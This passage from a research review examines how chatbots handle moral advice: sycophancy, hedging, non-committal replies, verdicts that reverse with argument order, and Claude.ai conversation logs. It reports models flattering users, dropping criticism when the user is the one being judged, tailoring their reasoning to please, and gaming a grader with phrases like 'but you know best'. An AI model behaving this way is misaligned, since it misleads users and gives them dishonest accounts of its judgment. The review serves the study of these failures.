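They tested both on 31 people in South Korea, who discussed three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o. The first was whether to report a friend who had confessed to a crime when an innocent person was under suspicion. The second was whether to tell a friend before her wedding that her fiancé had been unfaithful. The third was whether to help a sibling's failing business when doing so would put a romantic relationship at risk.

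Each participant talked with a different style of chatbot in each dilemma. The active chatbot praised the person's choice and disparaged the alternative. The passive one gave replies such as "This is entirely your decision, and whatever you choose is valid." The neutral one set out the advantages and disadvantages of both options and asked whether the person had considered them, which added some pressure to think. Participants chose an option and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Afterwards they answered questions about how open-minded their thinking had been.

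| | Active | Passive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in confidence | 9.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Freedom from dogmatism (1–7, higher is more open-minded) | 4.09 | 4.29 | 5.18 |

People changed their choice in only 3 of the 93 conversations (3.2%). Ryu and colleagues report that confidence rose significantly more with the two sycophantic styles, active and passive, than with the neutral one. Participants scored as more open-minded after talking to the neutral chatbot, and the active and passive styles didn't differ significantly on this measure.

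The interviews suggest that the passive style affected people differently. Most found it insincere. One felt that the chatbot's attitude amounted to "whatever choice you make is up to you", and people who felt this way tended to disengage because the conversation gave them nothing more to consider. Others took the chatbot's silence as approval and felt free to go ahead with their first decision. The neutral chatbot made people uncomfortable at first, but they later described their positions as more sophisticated or concrete.

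Participants who had already made up their minds liked the chatbot that validated them, while those who were still unsure preferred the one that challenged them. Someone who is undecided may therefore get little from being told that the decision is hers, because she already knows that.

It is less clear that withholding a view raised people's confidence. "Whatever you choose is valid" implies that neither option would be wrong, which is itself a moral claim, and a strong one when an innocent person might go to prison. A chatbot that said only "this is your decision" might have had a smaller effect. The study also had no group that rated its confidence twice without a conversation, so part of the increase in all three conditions may have come from spending more time on the dilemma.

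People felt about equally responsible for their decisions whichever style the AI used. The difference between the styles just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Still, the result does not clearly support the hope that leaving a decision to users makes them feel more responsible for it.

### Open approval

Much larger experiments have tested what happens when a chatbot openly takes the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments on 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real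 conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for half of them.

| | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the named source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who encountered the affirming AI with those who encountered the other one. Repairing the relationship included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Neither a warmer tone nor attributing the reply to a human significantly changed these effects. People also trusted the affirming AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

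The study didn't test a chatbot that withheld its opinion, telling users neither that they were right nor that they were wrong, so it can't show whether the effect would be closer to that of approval or disagreement. In the imagined conflicts, it compared approving replies with replies that took the other side. Some of the difference may therefore come from disagreement softening people's views rather than approval hardening them.

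An exploratory analysis in the paper's 2025 preprint found that the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may have narrowed users' attention to their own side. If so, the effect of a non-committal answer should depend on whether it discusses the other person. A good balanced survey describes that person's position, whereas "this is entirely your decision" mentions only the user and so might have an effect closer to that of approval.

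Seeming impartial could add to the effect. In the experiment that varied the named source, affirming replies influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective. This is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control how objective the adviser seemed. But a chatbot that openly declines to take sides may well look objective, and if users still sense approval in its answer, that approval could influence them more than open flattery would.

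### Whether silence favours the first opinion

Users may keep their first opinion if a chatbot says nothing for or against it. People in the Korean study nearly always kept theirs, but they did so with all three styles of chatbot, so their choices give no reason to think the chatbot's silence in particular was the cause. In the defence-spending study, people kept their first rating more often with the neutral chatbot than with the persuasive ones, as one would expect when the chatbot hasn't tried to change their minds.

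The more worrying possibility is that a chatbot's silence strengthens the user's first opinion. The best evidence is that confidence rose 3.7 points more on a 100-point scale with the passive chatbot than with the neutral one. That difference is small, comes from 31 people, and may be partly due to the assurance that any choice was valid. A few participants described taking silence as approval, so it is reasonable to suspect that some users do, but the size of the effect is unknown.

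Opposite effects could also cancel out in the average. The student starts at 0.3. If she takes a balanced survey to mean that the odds are even, and gives that a weight of 0.4, she moves up to 0.38. If she takes it as permission to keep quiet, as in the first section, she might move down to 0.2. A study with equal numbers of both kinds of reader would find almost no average change, even though every participant had moved. To detect this, researchers would need to ask participants what they thought the answer implied, as Wu and colleagues did when they asked which side the AI was on.

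An AI that declines to take a side also misses the chance to change a mistaken first opinion. When Tamura and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against people's judgments on the trolley problem, about a third switched sides. This suggests that people can change their minds about a moral dilemma when a chatbot gives them a reason to, though the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.2% in the Korean study because the dilemmas and scales were different.

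The user's first opinion also may not be their own. The student may be inclined to keep quiet because her friend begged her to that morning, or because another chatbot advised it. An answer that doesn't change her mind would then leave her deferring to the friend or the other chatbot.

### The case for declining

There are still good reasons for a chatbot to withhold a moral verdict. Doing so respects the user's own judgment and at least doesn't invite her to adopt the chatbot's values, the kind of deference that troubles Howell most. A student who works out for herself what she owes her friend may also understand her decision better and be more able to defend it.

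But respecting her judgment can also mean giving her an opinion. If she has thought about the essay for a week and asks for a second opinion, she has judged that one would help her. A friend who replied "only you can decide" might seem to be avoiding the question. The Korean study also suggests that questions and counterarguments would do more to help her think well than a reminder that the choice is hers.

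Another reason to decline to take a side is that thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions even after considering the same facts and arguments. A single verdict on such a question would hide a disagreement that the user ought to know about, and the chatbot may have no good grounds for preferring one side. This reason applies only where the disagreement is real. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the Reddit forum had judged 2,000 people to be in the wrong, yet 11 AI models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of those cases on average. Declining to judge would have been better, but it would still have hidden from these users that most other people thought they were in the wrong.

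The strongest reason for declining may be that so many people consult the same system. Human advisers also make mistakes, but they lean in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out across a society. If a million undecided people ask one chatbot about cases like the copied essay, and its verdict tips 5% of them towards reporting, 50,000 decisions move the same way. If that verdict is wrong, no other adviser reaches enough people to offset it. Declining avoids this and keeps the developer from settling moral questions for much of the public, whatever rules it sets for when its models decline.

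However, the million people would also all get the same kind of survey. If the chatbot tends to leave out the teacher, it would do so for everyone, and if "it's your decision" sounds like approval, a million people would take it as approval of their first opinion, good or bad. Users and critics can see a verdict and argue with it, but they would have to compare many balanced answers to notice that the teacher was always missing.

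## Observation of deployed models and their users

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what the AI said and how sure it sounded. When models generate their own answers, they differ widely in their confidence about moral choices. They hedge more when they disagree with a user than when they agree, and their verdicts can depend on who is asking or which argument comes first. In real conversations, people who rely on a chatbot's moral verdicts usually ask for them outright and rarely object to the answer.

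### How sure models are of a moral choice

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured how strongly 32 openly available models preferred one option to the other in trolley-type choices. In each, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. They generated 9,000 scenarios, 1,000 for each of nine features, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were obeying the law. They made each model begin its answer with "Case" and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word.

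They measured uncertainty by entropy, the measure of divided opinion from the theory section. For a model that gives one option a probability p,

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Kwon and colleagues calculated entropy in two ways. For total entropy, they averaged a model's probabilities across all scenarios and took the entropy of the average. For conditional entropy, they took the entropy of the model's probabilities in each scenario, then averaged those entropies. Total entropy minus conditional entropy is the mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice depends on the scenario. Three invented models, each given two scenarios, show how these measures behave.

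| Probability of "Case 1" in the two scenarios | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first model picks Case 1 in every scenario. The second is equally certain each time, but its choice depends on the scenario. The third is uncertain which case to pick. Only conditional entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a given dilemma.

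Among the real models, confidence varied more from model to model than from one moral feature to another. Most models in Google's Gemma family were very sure of their choices, while Meta's Llama models tended to be unsure, whatever the scenario was about. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally sure on both questions. A chatbot could therefore express its confidence faithfully and still give the student with the copied essay little idea of how hard her dilemma is, because that confidence might mainly reflect which company's model she is using.

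Kwon and colleagues then randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the models' attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each part of the text. They compared the models' choices with the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about the same kind of dilemma. At the 10% setting, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one didn't change. The researchers conclude that reducing a model's overconfidence can bring its moral decisions closer to people's.

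Their own measures make this conclusion doubtful. Total entropy and mutual information rose, but conditional entropy hardly changed, so the models' answers to each dilemma were, on average, about as certain as before. The change resembles a move from the first row of the table to the second. Perhaps the disturbance made the models less prone to picking the same option every time and more responsive to the scenario. That would be an improvement, but not one caused by greater uncertainty about each dilemma.

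The researchers also question whether a model should copy majority preferences, and they would rather have models learn moral uncertainty from their training data than have noise added afterwards. The probabilities of "1" and "2" don't measure how sure a model would sound in an ordinary reply, which has to be judged from its wording.

### When models hedge

A model's hedging can depend on its assigned relationship to the person asking. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied that relationship. In a neutral setting, most models expressed no uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were the same, so the extra hedges look more like deference to rank than a report of doubt.

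How well the models' wording matched the correctness of their answers varied just as much. In some settings a model used boosters for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, and in others it did the reverse. Stated percentages were off by as much as 44 points on average. When the researchers asked 100 questions in each of several academic subjects, they found that the same model could be well calibrated in one subject and badly calibrated in another. All the questions had known answers, so the results don't show how well models' hedges fit disputed moral questions. They also give no reason to assume that a model with a good record on history or medicine will hedge sensibly on moral topics such as loyalty.

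Part of the variation may come from the texts that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in several collections of text and found that the balance differed by genre. Expressions that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers. Moral questions come up in philosophy papers, sermons and advice columns, which probably differ a great deal in how much they hedge. If the student writes to a chatbot in the style of a letter to an advice columnist, its answer may sound as certain as a columnist's.

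The most relevant evidence on wording comes from Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions and counted the hedges and boosters in each sentence of the replies. The models hedged more and used fewer boosters when they disagreed with a post, wholly or in part, than when they agreed. Telling a model that the user had recently been sad, lonely or in some other emotional state increased its hedging in 35 of 49 combinations of model and emotion.

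A model might have good reason to be less sure when it disagrees, and the study didn't measure the models' internal confidence. But if tact explains the difference, the wording favours the user's existing view. The listener model from the theory section illustrates the size of this effect. The student starts with a belief of 0.3 that she should report her friend, and gives the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.4. Suppose the chatbot is 80% sure of its verdict either way, but sounds 95% sure when it agrees with her and only 65% sure when it disagrees.

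| The chatbot's verdict | Her belief if the wording matches its confidence | Her belief after tactful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet (agrees with her) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Report her (disagrees with her) | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In both cases she ends 6 points closer to keeping quiet than the chatbot's confidence justifies. The percentages are invented, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on them. A chatbot that hedges this way weakens the answers that could correct a user and strengthens the ones that confirm her opinion, even if the total number of hedges seems about right.

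### When the verdict itself changes

Models also change their conclusions. Li and colleagues took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", then sent the same post as if the user had written it. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk to people in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant gets 18 years in prison. One model's comment on the narrator described the juror's actions as highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. Its direct reply to the juror said that this must have been a surprising experience and that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the model was also told that the user had been feeling sad, its reply described the juror's satisfaction as understandable.

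When the person being judged was the user, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their critical verdicts. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. Flattery may not explain all of the drop, because the researchers asked for an evaluation in the first version but sent only the post in the second. A model might have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for an evaluation, although people write such posts to find out whether they were wrong.

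That explanation doesn't apply to the effect of emotion, because the models received the same post both times. Mentioning that the user had been lonely increased the share of withheld verdicts by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy.

On the opinion posts, models given information about a user's negative emotions seldom switched from disagreement to agreement, and instead became non-committal. GPT-4o did this most, although it had initially disagreed with only about 38 posts. When a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups, models replied that online discussions can become heated, without taking a position on the complaint. A user who gets a non-committal answer can't tell whether the chatbot assessed the question as balanced or withheld a critical view.

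The order of a user's arguments can change the moral advice a model gives. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini Pro). In each conversation, a scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers checked whether the advice stayed the same when nothing morally relevant had changed, not whether it was right.

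| What the researchers changed | Effect on the models' judgments |
|---|---|
| Which argument came first | 13–22% of judgments changed |
| Whether the arguments came in one message or two | 10–24% of judgments changed |
| Whether the user stated a view | Average shift of up to 6.5% towards that view |
| Whether the user also talked about something irrelevant, such as the weather | Little or no effect |

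The models adjusted their justifications as well as their verdicts to suit the user's view. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It is harder to notice than a changed verdict, because the user sees a reasoned argument and cannot tell that the model would have argued the opposite case for someone else. If reasons separate persuasion from deference, as the first section suggested, reasons chosen to please the user are a poor safeguard against deference.

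Kwon and colleagues report that an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) showed that models systematically favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and that fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, can strengthen this tendency. What counts as inaction depends partly on how the case is described. The student does nothing if she never mentions the essay. But if her university asks every student to sign a statement that they know of no cheating, keeping quiet requires her to sign something false. The wording of the question could matter too. A model biased towards answering "no" would answer no to both "Should I report her?" and "Is it all right to keep quiet?", and so give the student opposite advice.

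However, models' moral verdicts mostly stay the same when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues asked for each verdict on the narrator in five neutral wordings, such as "Please evaluate" and "What do you think about". Depending on the model, an average of 88% to 97% of the wordings produced the majority verdict. Tennant and colleagues deliberately used dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, so reversals are probably less common on easier questions. They also ran each conversation with a single random seed, so some reversals may be due to chance rather than order.

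Even so, reversals at this rate limit how sure a chatbot should sound. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, and swapping the order of the arguments reverses its verdict on 20 of them. For each of those 20, at most one of the two orders can produce the right verdict. If users are equally likely to choose either order, the chatbot will be right about these dilemmas at most half the time. Even if all its other verdicts are correct, it will be right on at most 80 + 10 = 90 of the 100 on average. So if it sounds 95% sure every time, a reader can tell that it is overconfident without knowing which verdicts are right.

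If a share f of verdicts reverses, accuracy can't be higher than 1 − f/2. Tennant and colleagues found that 13% to 22% of verdicts changed with order. If each change was a full reversal, the upper limit on accuracy is between 89% and 93.5%. Actual accuracy could be lower, because a stable verdict can still be wrong. The limit also assumes that each dilemma has one right answer.

If a chatbot's verdict on a dilemma reverses when the order of the details changes, it can be right in at most one of the two orders, or 50%. Suppose a student asks whether to report her friend over an essay. She mentions her classmates first and her friendship second, and the chatbot replies that she should clearly report her friend. In the other order, it would have said that she should clearly keep quiet. Nothing about the essay, the friend or the university justifies the word "clearly" in either reply. She sees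 only one reply, so she can't tell that the order mattered, but she could check in a minute by swapping the two sentences in a new conversation. That would test the verdict better than asking the chatbot how sure it is.

### What developers ask for and what training rewards

Developers describe the behaviour they want in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that developers often use such documents to generate training examples, but people's ratings of answers are still central to training. These ratings can conflict with the written rules. Reward models learn to predict how people would rate an answer, and then guide the chatbot's training. Ulmer and colleagues report a finding by Zhou and colleagues that reward models scored plain statements above statements with boosters and gave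 hedged statements negative scores. If a developer's written rules call for the chatbot to express doubt but raters dislike it, the chatbot's tone will depend on which influence is stronger.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, think that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even when it is well-intentioned. In the best kind of answer on their scale, the AI helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think you should report her" does not meet this standard, because it expresses doubt but still supplies the AI's judgment.

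Sharma and colleagues' standard conflicts with that of Li and colleagues. A chatbot that asks the juror what fairness means to him respects his right to reach his own view, but it withholds criticism it would have made of anyone else, which Li and colleagues would count as a failure. Their standard seems better here, because the juror has harmed someone outside the conversation, and clarifying his own values might never bring that person to mind. Sharma and colleagues' standard seems more suitable for someone choosing between two careers. The copied essay falls somewhere in between. A reply could tell the student plainly how her silence would harm her classmates and let her decide how much that matters.

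Ordinary training may do little to promote either standard. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected replies using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

The AI that graded these replies sometimes gave different grades to two replies with identical advice because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used a grader like this one to train models, the models could learn to add the phrase without changing their advice. Some users might take the phrase as approval, as a few did with the passively sycophantic chatbot in the Korean study.

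### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In their main study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with no bearing on the user's beliefs, values or decisions, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from none to severe on several scales. It also wrote descriptions of what had happened, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions.

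The scale closest to moral advice measures "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the AI's values override the user's own.

| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps her own authority |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgments, and the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong |
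| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI |

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe on this scale. If all of these came from the main sample, they made up about one in 190 of its conversations.

The sample includes every kind of use, and about 40% of it was software development, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude gives a verdict when someone asks a moral question. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the study's three main scales, which also cover distorted beliefs and delegated actions. A rating also depends on what the user does, so a chatbot that gave one firm verdict to someone who asked once might get only a mild rating.

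The classifier was fairly accurate when compared with human ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. It chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a user who keeps her authority and one who treats the AI as an arbiter are only one level apart. Moderate cases are so rare that rating even a small share of milder conversations one level too high would considerably inflate their count. The first filter lowered the count. In a test, it wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the main scales.

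In the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, Claude most often passed judgment on someone's character. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and colleagues "manipulative" after hearing one side of the story. It also told users what to do, whether they had acted rightly and what they deserved. In one group of conversations, it divided the blame for conflicts by percentage, an unusually clear case of false precision. Nearly all users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few disputed the one they got. Conversations on this scale mostly stayed at the same level throughout, whereas those that distorted users' beliefs about reality tended to escalate.

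It is harder to establish how often Claude expressed humility or turned a moral question back to the user's own values. Conversations in which it did so well belong at the bottom of the scale, but so do those in which values never came up, so the size of that category doesn't show how often it did. The descriptions of moderate and severe cases repeatedly mention that Claude did not redirect users to their own values, but those ratings are defined in nearly the same terms, so the descriptions aren't separate evidence about how Claude usually behaves.

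In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true of each of the three main scales. Because a thumb applies to the whole conversation, users may have been responding to sympathy or useful information more than to the verdict. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that people were less inclined to use a medical chatbot that expressed doubt.

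The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe ratings grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the overall increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have had fewer other reasons to leave a rating as models made fewer simple mistakes.

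### What conversation logs leave open

Firm verdicts and deferential users appear together in these conversations partly because of how the researchers selected them. A conversation counts as moderate or severe when the user relies on the AI and the AI acts as an arbiter, so the pattern alone doesn't show that Claude's firm wording made users defer to it.

The user could also influence the chatbot, since someone who wants a verdict may keep asking until it stops hedging. Or a third factor could produce both the confidence and the agreement. A painful breakup, for example, could make a person want certainty and lead the chatbot to comfort her. In all three cases, the log would contain a confident chatbot and a user who agrees with it.

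The logs also stop when the user closes the window. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people had acted on what they read, and found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no case in the main sample where a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't her own, but their method could hardly have detected one because it relied on users returning to the same conversation to express regret. If the student absorbs the chatbot's view of loyalty so thoroughly that it feels like her own, she has nothing to regret. She might also report her friend, lose the friendship and never return to the conversation.

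A developer could settle the question of cause by showing a random half of consenting users moral answers with honest hedges and the other half plain ones, then counting how many asked someone else, changed their minds or returned for another verdict. Finding out what people did afterwards would mean contacting them. Researchers have already followed people over time in randomised trials. One by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their well-being didn't improve.
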